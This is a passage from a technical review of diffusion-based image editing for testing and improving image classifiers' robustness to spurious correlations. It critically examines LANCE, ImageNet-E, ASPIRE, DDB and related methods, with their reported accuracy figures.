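| Deep augmentation | 2.42 | 4.24 | 3.70 | 2.83 | 3.70 |
| Style augmentation | 2.42 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 2.80 | 3.10 |

Random prompts use random word vectors, so they can show whether any strange image would help. On Common Corruptions, random prompts didn't help, but feedback from the classifier did. On 3D Common Corruptions, random prompts gave the U-Net most of the gain.

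The last two rows use no diffusion model. Deep augmentation passes the photograph through an image-to-image network while disturbing the network's internal values, and style augmentation repaints the photograph in another style. Yeo and colleagues say that both perform comparably to adversarial prompts. That is fair for the U-Net, but on Common Corruptions the DPT network did much better with either of them than with adversarial prompts. Both also need much less compute. Finding one adversarial prompt took about 30 minutes on a high-end GPU, and the U-Net experiment used 32 prompts and 80,000 generated images.

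Searching, generating and retraining for eight rounds didn't help either, compared with one round using the same total number of prompts and images.

### Chosen edits against random ones

Two 2026 studies compare classifier feedback with random choice more directly, though neither uses prompts. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognize traffic signs and tested them in snow and rain. They added weather to the training images with a learned, non-diffusion model. A vector controlled how the weather looked, and they chose it in three ways: at random, as the worst of ten random draws, or by ten gradient steps that raise the classifier's loss.

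In the heaviest snow, accuracy was 76.1%, 76.2% and 75.8% respectively. In the heaviest rain, accuracy was 62.8% with gradient steps and 59.2% with random draws. Training on milder rain gave 70.2% with gradient steps and 66.1% with random draws, the only significant difference in four tests. Random draws needed roughly a tenth of the computation.

All three beat AugMix, which mixes several simple distortions, but that baseline looks too weak. In the heaviest rain, the network with AugMix reached only 29.7%, while the one with no augmentation reached 57.9%. This may be partly because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues left out the consistency loss that AugMix normally uses.

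Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, come closer to background editing. Their model outlines camouflaged animals, and a generator paints new backgrounds around animals cut out of real photographs. They sorted 4,040 unlabelled real images into 75 clusters, measured how unsure the model was on each cluster, and added 1,000 generated images resembling the clusters where it was least sure. For comparison, they instead added 1,000 generated images chosen at random.

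Over eight training runs each, the chosen images scored 0.0024 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the difference set in advance as the threshold for a real effect. Using the model's true test error instead of its uncertainty made no difference, and targeting the clusters where the model was most certain did no worse. The test could detect an effect of 0.02, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

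Dobhal and Singh's result doesn't directly refute guided adversarial prompts, since they chose among images made beforehand instead of optimizing new ones. The difference in data is probably more important. On fully correlated Waterbirds, nearly all the classifier's errors have one cause, which the prompts can correct. When errors have many small causes, knowing where they occur seems to be much less useful.

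### Weather edits against plain augmentation

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, provide a useful comparison on real photographs. They turned clear-weather driving scenes into fog, rain, snow and night scenes, then tested on real photographs of those conditions. Their full pipeline renders matching clear and bad-weather scenes in a driving simulator, makes them more realistic with a diffusion model, and uses them to train a separate image-to-image network. That network edits the real photographs, so the diffusion model affects the edits only indirectly. Plain augmentation in this comparison meant colour shifts, blurring, overlays and similar operations.

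For object detection, average precision (a score out of 100) was 32.5 with plain augmentation and 33.0 with the pipeline minus its diffusion step. Adding the diffusion step lowered it to 32.2 or 32.3, depending on the model. Training on real bad-weather photographs gave 36.4, far above every synthetic method.

For the task of labelling each pixel, Shapiro and colleagues combined plain augmentation with two kinds of generated image, one of which was simulator scenes restyled by diffusion. The score is the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

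| Training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 75.1 |
| Plus plain augmentation | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 75.9 |
| Plus plain augmentation and generated images | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 |
| Plus real bad-weather photographs | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

The generated images raised the overall score by 0.6 points over plain augmentation, but the only clear gain was on clear-weather photographs. They produced no measurable gain in fog, rain, snow or darkness, the conditions they were meant to imitate.

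## LANCE: testing classifiers on edited images

Unlike the methods described so far, which edit training images, *LANCE* (Language-guided Counterfactual Images; Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits test images and does not change the classifier. It starts from a labelled photograph, changes one thing in it, such as the background or the weather, and checks whether the classifier still gives the right answer. If the classifier recognizes a dog sled on snow but not the same sled on a beach, it was probably relying on the snow.

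A few images mislabeled because of editing mistakes usually do little harm among thousands of training images, but in a test each one can count as a classifier error. Lower accuracy on edited images is therefore evidence of a spurious correlation only if the edits left the object intact and the label correct.

### From caption to edited photograph

LANCE needs no object masks and no list of suspected weaknesses. It works as follows:

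1. BLIP-2, a later version of the captioning model in ALIA, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. The language model LLaMA-7B rewrites one part of the caption: the subject, the object, the background (which includes the weather), an adjective, or the domain, for example from a photo to a painting.
3. A text filter drops the edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the class label or to the words they replace.
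4. Stable Diffusion 1.4 edits the photograph to fit the new caption, using null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt.
5. Image filters drop edits that don't follow the new caption.

LLaMA-7B learned step 2 from only about 600 examples, which GPT-3.5 wrote by editing COCO captions. For a hockey puck on a wooden table, the fine-tuned model's suggestions included a marble table, a busy hockey arena and a thunderstorm.

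In step 4, the editor copies the original's self-attention maps, which record how the parts of a picture relate to each other, during a fraction of the denoising steps. A new background needs a smaller fraction, because the copied maps hold the old layout in place. LANCE tries fractions from 0.4 to 0.9 and scores the results with CLIP's image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$:

$$\cos\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x),\; E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big)$$

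Here $x$ and $c$ are the original photograph and caption, and $x'$ and $c'$ are the edited ones. The score is high when the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. The paper defines the score as one minus this cosine and keeps images that score above a threshold, but this is presumably a mistake, because it would keep the worst edits. The edited image must also fit the new caption better than the old one.

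None of these filters checks the object by itself. The text filter uses only text, and CLIP scores the whole image. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 caption edits by hand and found that 89% changed the intended factor and that the text filter made few mistakes. In one mistake, for the class "space bar", the filter allowed "typewriter" to become "painting", although paintings don't usually have space bars.

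### Accuracy on Hard ImageNet

The test used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. The classes include dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt and swimming cap. All the classifiers were already trained. CLIP picks the class name that best fits the image, and ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network than ResNet-50.

Prabhu and colleagues made two comparison sets. For the first, they inverted each photograph and regenerated it with its caption unchanged. For the second, they replaced one random word of the caption instead of using LLaMA-7B to edit it. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's top prediction is correct.

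| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86% | 79.86% | 78.81% | 74.01% |
| ViT-B | 85.42% | 85.42% | 81.91% | 79.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.42% | 85.24% | 85.79% | 81.18% |
| CLIP | 56.25% | 55.90% | 50.13% | 48.27% |

ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points on LANCE's edited images, ViT-B 6.4, ConvNeXt 4.2 and CLIP 8.0. The models lost almost nothing on reconstructed images. The effects of random word changes ranged from a slight gain for ConvNeXt to a loss of 6.1 points for CLIP.

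Prabhu and colleagues conclude that LANCE generates harder tests than random changes do. That holds for top-1 accuracy but not for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the classifier's five most probable classes. Both kinds of edit lower top-5 accuracy by 3.2 points on average. Random changes may also alter the word for the object itself, since neither of the two rules that Prabhu and colleagues list for them prevents this.

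The drops also compare two different sets of images. The paper describes 750 original photographs, 50 per class, but no whole number out of 750 gives 79.86%. The percentages for the originals all fit a set of 576 images, and those for the edits fit the 781 images the paper reports. Some photographs therefore supplied several edits, and others probably supplied none.

This matters because LANCE produced many edits for some classes, such as swimming cap, and few for others, such as hockey puck. If the classes with many edits were already harder, accuracy would fall even if editing had no effect. Swimming cap was among the hardest classes in the edited set. Comparing each edit only with its own source photograph would remove the problem.

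Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. With 576 and 781 images, a difference between the two sets has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, if we treat the sets as independent. The drops are two to three times that large, so they probably aren't noise, but their exact sizes and the ranking of the four classifiers mean little.

### Background edits and dog sleds

Prabhu and colleagues compared the five kinds of edit by measuring how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class changed between each photograph and its edited version. Background edits changed confidence most, followed by domain edits.

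That is weaker evidence that classifiers depend on backgrounds than it seems, for two reasons. The measure is an absolute difference, so a rise in confidence from 60% to 80% counts as much as a fall from 80% to 60%. Background edits also tend to change the most pixels, so a classifier that doesn't particularly depend on backgrounds could still react most to them.

LANCE is more convincing as a way of finding specific weaknesses. For each class, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes into five clusters and looked for the clusters that moved the classifier's confidence most. ResNet-50 turned out to be sensitive to:

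- the color of the background for howler monkeys;
- the type of vehicle for seat belts;
- the change from photo to painting for sunglasses.

In the best-known finding, ResNet-50 no longer recognized a dog sled after an edit turned the sled's huskies into schnauzers. The model's confidence also fell significantly when the new dogs belonged to other popular sled-dog breeds. Breed doesn't define a dog sled, so this looks like a spurious correlation. An ordinary test set would hardly reveal it, because most of the sleds there presumably have huskies too.

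A person listing backgrounds to vary would probably not include dog breed, which is a good argument for letting a language model propose the changes. Still, the finding about breed rests on generated images. Prabhu and colleagues note that other datasets confirm some of their results, such as the one on howler monkeys, but they report no matching test with real photographs of schnauzers pulling sleds.

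### How much wrong labels could explain

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 edited images, ten for each kind of edit. Ratings run from 1 to 5, with 5 the best. Edit success measures whether the image shows the requested change, and fidelity measures whether the edit changed only what it needed to. Label consistency is the share of answers in which the rater found the original label still plausible.

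| | Realism | Edit success | Fidelity | Label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 97% |
| Object | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 94% |
| Adjective | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Domain | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 93% |
| Background | 4.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 93% |
| All | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 95% |

Background edits changed predictions the most but were also the least reliable. They had the lowest edit success, because the editor sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture. They also had the lowest fidelity and, together with domain edits, the lowest label consistency.

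Overall label consistency is 95%, so the label is wrong for about 39 of the 781 images. These images could matter because the drops in accuracy are only 4 to 8 points. To see how much, suppose the classifier was marked wrong on all 39 because the label was no longer true. We could leave them out. But in the worst case for LANCE, the classifier would have been right on every one if the edit had kept the label true, so we should count them all as correct.

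| Classifier | Reported drop | Drop with the 39 images left out | Drop with the 39 counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.85 | 1.96 | 0.86 |
| ViT-B | 6.42 | 2.26 | 1.42 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.24 | none | none |
| CLIP | 7.98 | 5.44 | 2.99 |

Wrong labels could thus account for all of ConvNeXt's drop and most of ResNet-50's and ViT-B's. Only CLIP's drop would remain clearly above zero, and random word changes caused almost as large a drop for CLIP as LANCE did.

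The true effect is probably smaller. Classifiers also make mistakes on correctly labelled images, and a classifier may still answer "howler monkey" for a monkey that the editor has painted purple. Some unedited ImageNet photographs might also fail the label question, and the study included none for comparison. But with a sample of only 50 images, the rate could be 8% rather than 5%, and the worst case would then account for CLIP's drop too.

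Wrong labels are an even bigger problem for anyone who reads the failures one by one. ResNet-50 misclassified 203 of the 781 edited images. If all 39 mislabelled images were among them, they would make up almost a fifth of its apparent failures.

### Damage to the object

Prabhu and colleagues use the reconstructions to argue that the drop doesn't come from generating the images. The reconstructions do rule out damage from inversion, but they follow each photograph's own caption, so they don't test for damage an edit might do when it overwrites part of the picture. The FID score measures the distance between two collections of images and is 0 when they match. Compared with the originals, the reconstructions scored 13.6 and LANCE's edits 55.4. Some of that gap is the intended change, but we can't tell how much from the reconstructions.

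In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) tested whether LANCE changes only the background. They ran LANCE's public code on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with prompts for new backgrounds and evaluated seven classifiers, including ResNet-50 and several transformers. Average accuracy fell from 97.7% to 85.4%, a drop of 12.3 points. Then they masked out the background in the originals and the edits. If LANCE had changed only the background, accuracy would be the same on both sets. Accuracy was 84.4% on the originals and 71.6% on the edits, a drop of 12.8 points.

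This is the strongest evidence against reading LANCE's accuracy drops as a measure of background reliance. It probably overstates the damage somewhat. Classifiers have less information when the background is missing, so a small change to the object can lower their accuracy more. If the edit shifted the object slightly and the mask stayed where it was, the mask would also cut off part of the object. Malik and colleagues also had a rival method to promote. But even if the damage is half as large as it looks, LANCE's background edits are not clean tests of background reliance.

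Malik and colleagues' own method, ObjectCompose, segments the object automatically and repaints everything else with an inpainting model. Repainting from the photograph's own BLIP-2 caption should give a similar scene, but it still lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Colorful backgrounds lowered it by 14.3 points and strange textures by 16.2, though they report only the most damaging prompt of each kind. Most classifiers also already got the 1,000 photographs right, so almost any change could only lower accuracy.

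Inpainting can also make a test too easy. When the prompt was "a picture of a" followed by the class name, the CLIP classifiers' accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.6%. Malik and colleagues suggest that this is because the diffusion model uses CLIP's text encoder, so its pictures are easier for CLIP to classify. The prompt may also have added extra signs of the class to the background.

### ImageNet-E: masks and a fixed set of changes

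Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, avoided most of the damage to objects by using human-made masks. They made 11 versions of each of 4,352 animal photographs from ImageNet, 47,872 images in all. The versions vary the background and the animal's size, position and angle.

The background edits don't use prompts. They make the scene's texture simpler or busier. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$, measures its complexity as the total strength of its spatial frequencies, and shifts the next step along the gradient of that complexity:

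$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum \big|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(\hat{x}_0))\big|, \qquad \text{shift} = \lambda\,\Sigma_t\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_c$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{A}$ takes the amplitudes, and $\Sigma_t$ is the variance of the step. A positive $\lambda$ makes the background busier, and a negative $\lambda$ makes it plainer. The method then adds noise to the original animal to match the current noise level and puts it back into place, as in inpainting.

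Busier backgrounds ($\lambda = 20$) lowered accuracy by about 9 points on average. Li, Chen and colleagues also ran the process with $\lambda = 0$, which adds noise and removes it without guiding the result. This is a better control than LANCE's reconstructions because it repaints the background the same way the real edits do.

| Classifier | Control | Plainer background | Busier background | Animal shrunk to 5% of the image |
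|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 7.30 | 13.35 | 21.26 |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 5.32 | 8.43 | 14.51 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 3.75 | 4.86 | 9.47 |
| CLIP | 4.88 | 11.56 | 15.28 | 25.31 |

The figures are losses in percentage points. Li, Chen and colleagues call the control's loss negligible. It is small compared with the effect of the edits for most classifiers, but for CLIP it is about a third of the effect of a busier background. Subtracting the control's loss gives a fairer estimate, for example 11.4 points for ResNet-50 and 10.4 for CLIP.

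Shrinking the animal hurt every classifier in the table more than a busier background did. The larger limitation for testing spurious correlations is that background complexity doesn't specify a setting, such as water. ImageNet-E can show that a busy background confuses a classifier, but not that the classifier treats water as a sign of waterbirds. LANCE's captions can specify water, though its editor preserves the bird less well.

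### Dataset Interfaces: generated plates against generated plates

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, generated test images from scratch. They used textual inversion to learn a word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and put it into prompts such as "a photo of a $S_*$ in the grass". They then compared accuracy on these images with accuracy on generated images without the added setting. Both sets come from the same generator, so its own effect on accuracy largely cancels out, whereas LANCE compares edits with real photographs.

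Vendrow and colleagues use plates as an example of a misleading test. When Stable Diffusion drew "a photo of a plate in the grass", an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the images right, which would suggest that grass severely hurts its accuracy. With the learned word for "plate", grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%. The difference was that ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty. The classifier scored 6% on generated empty plates even when the prompt didn't mention grass. The researchers then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and on grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the problem.

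The prompt changed two things at once, and the test would have identified the wrong one as the cause of the classifier's error. LANCE is less prone to this problem because its edits start from a real photograph. But its editing model has learned associations that can cause unintended changes. When a caption edit replaced "woman" with "lifeguard", the model also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender.

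Vendrow and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each of 23 changes to things such as background, weather, lighting and style, then discarded those that failed CLIP checks for the object and the setting. About 80% of the grass images and 60% of the water images passed. Classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to do better on images with changed backgrounds, but the gains were much smaller for changes of lighting, such as studio light or dusk.

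### Newer editors and vision-language models

Since 2025, much of this work has moved to vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that forms hypotheses about what a classifier relies on, then edits images by written instruction to see how the classifier's score changes. *Differences That Matter* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write questions and editing commands that make a vision-language model fail, then uses the failures to correct the vision-language model. Its language model learns which changes cause failures, whereas LANCE's proposes changes without knowing how the classifier reacts to them.

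An auditor that learns to cause failures can succeed by making the label wrong, as some of Yeo and colleagues' adversarial prompts did. Checks on the edits therefore matter more for these methods than for LANCE, and several papers from autumn 2026 put more effort into them:

- **An edit that changes nothing.** *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses the editor Qwen-Image-Edit to remove objects from 500 pictures, and then tells the same editor to leave the same pictures as they are. In one of the two ways of asking for answers, the empty edits shifted the model's answer probabilities by 0.035 on average, and removing an object shifted them by 0.061 more. The empty edit therefore accounts for about a third of the whole shift.
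- **Changes somewhere else.** *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) repaints a patch of background as large as the object in question. In two models this moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of 100 edited pictures, perhaps from traces such as its shadow. For Waterbirds, the paper pairs each bird on a mismatched background with one pasted onto a matching background, so both pictures contain a pasted bird.
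- **The same generator for both sets.** *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has Gemini redraw the real photographs too, so that real and altered scenes share the same look. Of 936 altered pictures, 510 were good enough to keep. About 90% passed for changes of color or shape, but only 36% for changes in the number of objects.

The last figures suggest that newer generators still often fail on requests that go against what they usually draw, although some pictures were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality. The tasks did not include background changes.

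In *VLTest*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) check the failures directly. They alter pictures with VQGAN, an older generator that doesn't use diffusion, and test eight vision-language models. An automatic check confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those, so 5% to 11% of the confirmed failures were still wrong. That is a lower share than on LANCE, where wrong labels could account for a fifth of ResNet-50's failures, but it is too high to trust any single example without looking at it.

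### Retraining on the failures

If LANCE finds real weaknesses, training on its images should fix them. Li, Togo and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, tried this with three ImageNet classifiers and four Hard ImageNet classes. They retrained only the last layer on LANCE-style edits, then mixed 30% of the new weights with 70% of the old so the classifiers wouldn't forget other classes.

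Before retraining, their edits lowered ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy on the four classes they chose by between 10 points (skis) and 42 points (howler monkeys). Prabhu and colleagues had measured a drop of 2.9 points across all 15 classes. The choice of classes may explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it, so the size of the drop seems to depend heavily on who runs LANCE.

Li, Togo and colleagues edited the same validation photographs they later used for testing, so the gains on that set may be inflated. They also collected a separate set of harder real photographs, and the table gives top-5 accuracy on this harder set, averaged over the four classes.

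| Classifier | No retraining | Plain augmentation | LANCE-style edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 78.0% | 82.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.2% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| VGG-16 | 61.5% | 61.3% | 64.2% |

Retraining on the edits beat plain augmentation by 2.7 points on average. It did better in nine of the twelve combinations of classifier and class, worse in two and the same in one. Most of the percentages are consistent with a test of only 65 to 80 photographs per class, so a single photograph changes the score by more than a point, and there are no error bars. Retraining probably helped a little, but the experiment doesn't show that it fixed the weaknesses LANCE had found, because the gains aren't broken down by kind of edit and there is no comparison with randomly chosen edits.

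ImageNet-E offers a simpler comparison. After finding that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, Li, Chen and colleagues retrained it while randomly replacing the backgrounds of 8,781 training images that came with masks. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.0% on ImageNet-E and by slightly more, from 77.5% to 79.0%, on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. The retraining therefore improved the classifier overall without making it noticeably less sensitive to the edits.

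## ASPIRE, DDB and SAGE: creating the rare combinations

A method can generate only the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, rather than putting every class into every scene as ALIA does. This requires knowing which groups are rare, which is difficult when the backgrounds are unlabelled. The methods below find these groups in different ways, and some edit the object instead of the background.

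### Asking for the missing group by name

If the user knows which group is missing, the simplest approach is to ask Stable Diffusion for "a waterbird on land". *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (Basu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tried this. More than half of the examples shown in the extended version (2025) contain water, even with a negative prompt to exclude it, because the generator, like the classifier, associates waterbirds with water.

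Clustered DreamBooth sorts the training images of each known group into clusters of similar pictures and fine-tunes a copy of Stable Diffusion on each cluster. A classifier then trains on the generated images, and only its last layer trains on real photographs. On a version of Waterbirds in which 99.9% of backgrounds match the bird, the method reached 84.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 23.5% for GroupDRO. On the standard split GroupDRO did better, at 91.4% to 88.1%, so the generated images help mainly when there are almost no real minority images.

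The two-stage training comes from FFR, which Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) introduced in *From Fake to Real*. FFR generates equal numbers of images for every group, trains a model on them, and then fine-tunes it on the real photographs. Its prompts name the spurious feature, so the user has to know what that feature is.

FFR keeps the two kinds of image apart because mixing them can create a new shortcut. Suppose we add enough generated landbirds on water to balance the training set. Nearly all the real photographs of water still show waterbirds. A classifier that can tell generated images from real ones could learn that real water means "waterbird" and generated water means "landbird", and it would still fail on a real landbird on water. Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding images can never remove this correlation, because the real photographs stay as skewed as they were. The proof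 doesn't show that classifiers use the shortcut, but the experiments suggest that they do:

- On SpuCo Animals, a set of dogs and birds whose surroundings go with their class, adding a balanced generated set to the real images gave 48.9% WGA. Training on the same kinds of images in two stages gave 72.6%.
- On Waterbirds, Basu and colleagues got 77.9% from mixing and 88.1% from two stages.

### ASPIRE: removing things until the classifier fails

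ASPIRE doesn't need the user to name the spurious feature. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *ASPIRE*, look for it by removing things from photographs and checking whether the classifier still gets them right:

1. Train a classifier with ERM and take a random sample of the training images that it classifies correctly. Most of these belong to majority groups.
2. Write a caption for each image with a captioning model.
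3. Have GPT-4 list the foreground objects and the background in each caption, leaving out the object that defines the class, and suggest a contrasting background. For a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow, labelled "dog sled", it lists the man, the dogs and the snow, and suggests a desert.
4. Change one item at a time. A segmentation model and an inpainting model erase each foreground object, and InstructPix2Pix replaces the background.
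5. If the classifier now gets the image wrong, count the missing item as a possible spurious feature of that class and keep the edited image.
6. For each class, take the three most frequent items, learn a new word from the edited images that lack them, and generate more images with that word.

The paper's introduction says that step 1 uses misclassified images, but its algorithm uses correctly classified ones, which fits the purpose better.

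This procedure found sensible associations without human suggestions. On Waterbirds, it linked landbirds with forests, woods and branches, and waterbirds with lakes, beaches and river banks. It linked dog sleds with dogs and snow.

But an error after an edit can also mean that the edit destroyed the object. For the class "space bar", the procedure lists the keyboard as a spurious feature. Erasing a keyboard usually erases its space bar too, so the classifier's changed prediction is correct. Step 5 keeps the edits that cause errors, so it will tend to keep such cases. Ghosh and colleagues show two related failures. Erasing a person also erased the person's glasses, and InstructPix2Pix sometimes changed the foreground object along with the background.

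Ghosh and colleagues added the generated images to the training data of nine existing methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) for three of them. "Untargeted images" come from a generator that imitates the training set without removing anything. In SpuCo Dogs, small dogs appear mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. For Hard ImageNet, Ghosh and colleagues collected a test set of 375 photographs with the usual context and 375 without it.

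| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCo Dogs | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.4% | 43.4% | 42.3% | 12.6% |
| ERM + untargeted images | 71.8% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 10.7% |
| ERM + ASPIRE | 78.7% | 50.5% | 51.6% | 50.1% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| GroupDRO + ASPIRE | 92.8% | 90.1% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| DFR | 81.7% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 33.3% |
| DFR + ASPIRE | 85.3% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 37.5% |

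ASPIRE raised WGA in all 36 combinations of method and dataset. Untargeted images lowered it every time, presumably because they repeat the correlation.

Ghosh and colleagues summarize the gains as 1 to 38 points, but 34 of the 36 lie between 1.2 and 9.3. The 37.5-point gain on Hard ImageNet is probably due more to a weak baseline than to the method. GroupDRO should help little there because the training set has no minority images, yet it scored 65.6% and ERM scored 12.6%, so the ERM network may simply have been poorly trained.

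On Waterbirds, the gain for ERM was 4.3 points, but average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 89.6%. The small gain isn't surprising, because ASPIRE added only 240 images, the same as the number of real minority images. Even if all of them had mismatched backgrounds, the background would still match the bird in 90.5% of the training set. Ghosh and colleagues also used the group labels to decide how many images to add to each class, so the method still partly depended on them.

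Leaving out the search for spurious backgrounds lowered the average WGA across the datasets from 71.8% to 66.4%, and leaving out the search for foreground objects lowered it to 70.7%. (The paper's text swaps these two results.) Training on the edited images alone, without generating new ones, gave 65.8%, so the edits helped mostly as examples for the generator.

### DDB: a different bird in the same place

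*DDB* (Diffusion Driven Balancing), which Parast, Azam and Akhtar presented in 2025, replaces the object instead of the background. To get a waterbird on land, it starts from an image of a landbird in a forest, keeps the forest and paints a waterbird over the landbird.

Painting each class into typical pictures of the other class produces the minority groups without anyone having to identify the spurious feature. When a waterbird replaces a landbird, the label changes but whatever tends to accompany landbirds stays in the picture. The user only has to name the kind of object to replace, such as "bird".

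Textual inversion learns one word for landbirds and one for waterbirds, each from 20 to 40 pictures. Parast and colleagues take these pictures from the minority groups, which they identify with group labels on the validation set or by looking for training images with a high loss. Using minority-group pictures guards against bad masks. If the mask around a duck includes some of the lake, the model has to repaint that part too, and a landbird word learned from landbirds on water will tend to make it paint water there.

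For each class, the method picks typical images by taking the training images on which an ERM classifier has the lowest loss, on the assumption that these belong to the majority group. This worked well for landbirds. Only 8 of the 1,300 selected images showed water, whereas a random sample would have included about 65. For waterbirds it filtered out nothing, because the number of images to select was set so high that the method took every waterbird in the training set, including all 56 on land.

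LangSAM, a text-prompted segmentation model, outlines the bird. Stable Diffusion 2 then repaints the outlined region with the prompt "A photo of a [word] bird", and the resulting image gets the new bird's label.

**Pruning.** Two checks remove failed edits, and both use the ERM classifier. The probability check drops an image if the classifier still gives the *old* class at least its average probability on that class's training images, since the old bird is then probably still there. The attribution check uses integrated gradients, a technique that divides a change in a classifier's output among the pixels. With $x$ the original, $x'$ the edit, $M$ the mask and $f_{\text{new}}$ the classifier's score for the new class, it computes

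$$\rho = \sum_k M_k\,(x'_k - x_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\text{new}}\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)}{\partial x_k}\,d\alpha$$

and drops the image if $\rho$ is below a threshold. This looks more complicated than it is. Summed over *all* pixels, the expression equals $f_{\text{new}}(x') - f_{\text{new}}(x)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Pixels outside the mask barely change, so they should contribute little. The check therefore asks, roughly, whether the score for the new class went up enough, and subtracting two ordinary predictions would probably do about as well.

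A classifier that relies on the background does less harm here than in ALIA's filter. The edit leaves the background unchanged, so any change in the score has to come from the bird. This still requires a classifier that has learned something about birds, but ERM networks usually have.

**Retraining.** The classifier then trains on the real and generated images together, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{gen},1} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{gen},2}$$

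where the last two terms are the average losses on the generated images of each class. The supplement to *DDB* lists $\gamma_1 = 6$ and $\gamma_2 = 10$ for Waterbirds.

The WGA figures in the table are those reported by Parast and colleagues. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs. Training cats appear with beds and sofas, training dogs with benches and bikes, and all test animals with shelves. DaC is an earlier method that combines the object from one image with the rest of another, without a diffusion model. All methods except ERM used group labels on the validation set.

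| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| DaC | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DDB without pruning | 91.3% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| DDB | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |

On Waterbirds, DDB is 18 points ahead of ERM but only 0.1 ahead of DFR, which generates no images. DFR beats DDB on CelebA. DDB compares best on MetaShift, where it leads DaC by 3 points and DFR by 8.

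DDB's gain over ERM also combines the effect of new images with the effect of reweighting, because the generated images have weights of 6 and 10 and dominate the training loss. Parast and colleagues don't test the same weights on the real minority images, so we can't tell how much the generated images add.

The learned word matters, but the evidence is noisy. WGA on Waterbirds was 88.9% without it, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% when the word was learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 pictures. There is no obvious reason why 30 pictures should work much better than both 20 and 40, and 93.0% is the headline result. The reported spread of ±0.1 covers only repeated retraining, not relearning the word or regenerating the images, so the spread over full runs could easily be a percentage point or two.

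Pruning removed 924 of about 2,400 edits on Waterbirds and three quarters of the dog-to-cat edits on MetaShift. In many of the pruned MetaShift photographs, the dog was tiny or missing, so the mask covered something else.

Compared with background editing, replacing the object has different risks:

- The background is real, so there is no forest that looks generated and no leftover rim of water around the bird.
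- The bird is not real. Its variety depends on what one learned word can express, and it has to fit into the outline of the bird it replaces.
- A failed edit does more damage. If the model paints another landbird where a waterbird should be, the training set gains a landbird in a forest labelled "waterbird".

*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCGS, which takes the training images that an ERM classifier gets wrong, keeps the region that caused the error, and uses Stable Diffusion to paint the true class around it. SCGS raised WGA on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 77.9%. It needs a classifier that still makes training errors, and a fully trained large network may make none.

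### Why CelebA is not a background problem

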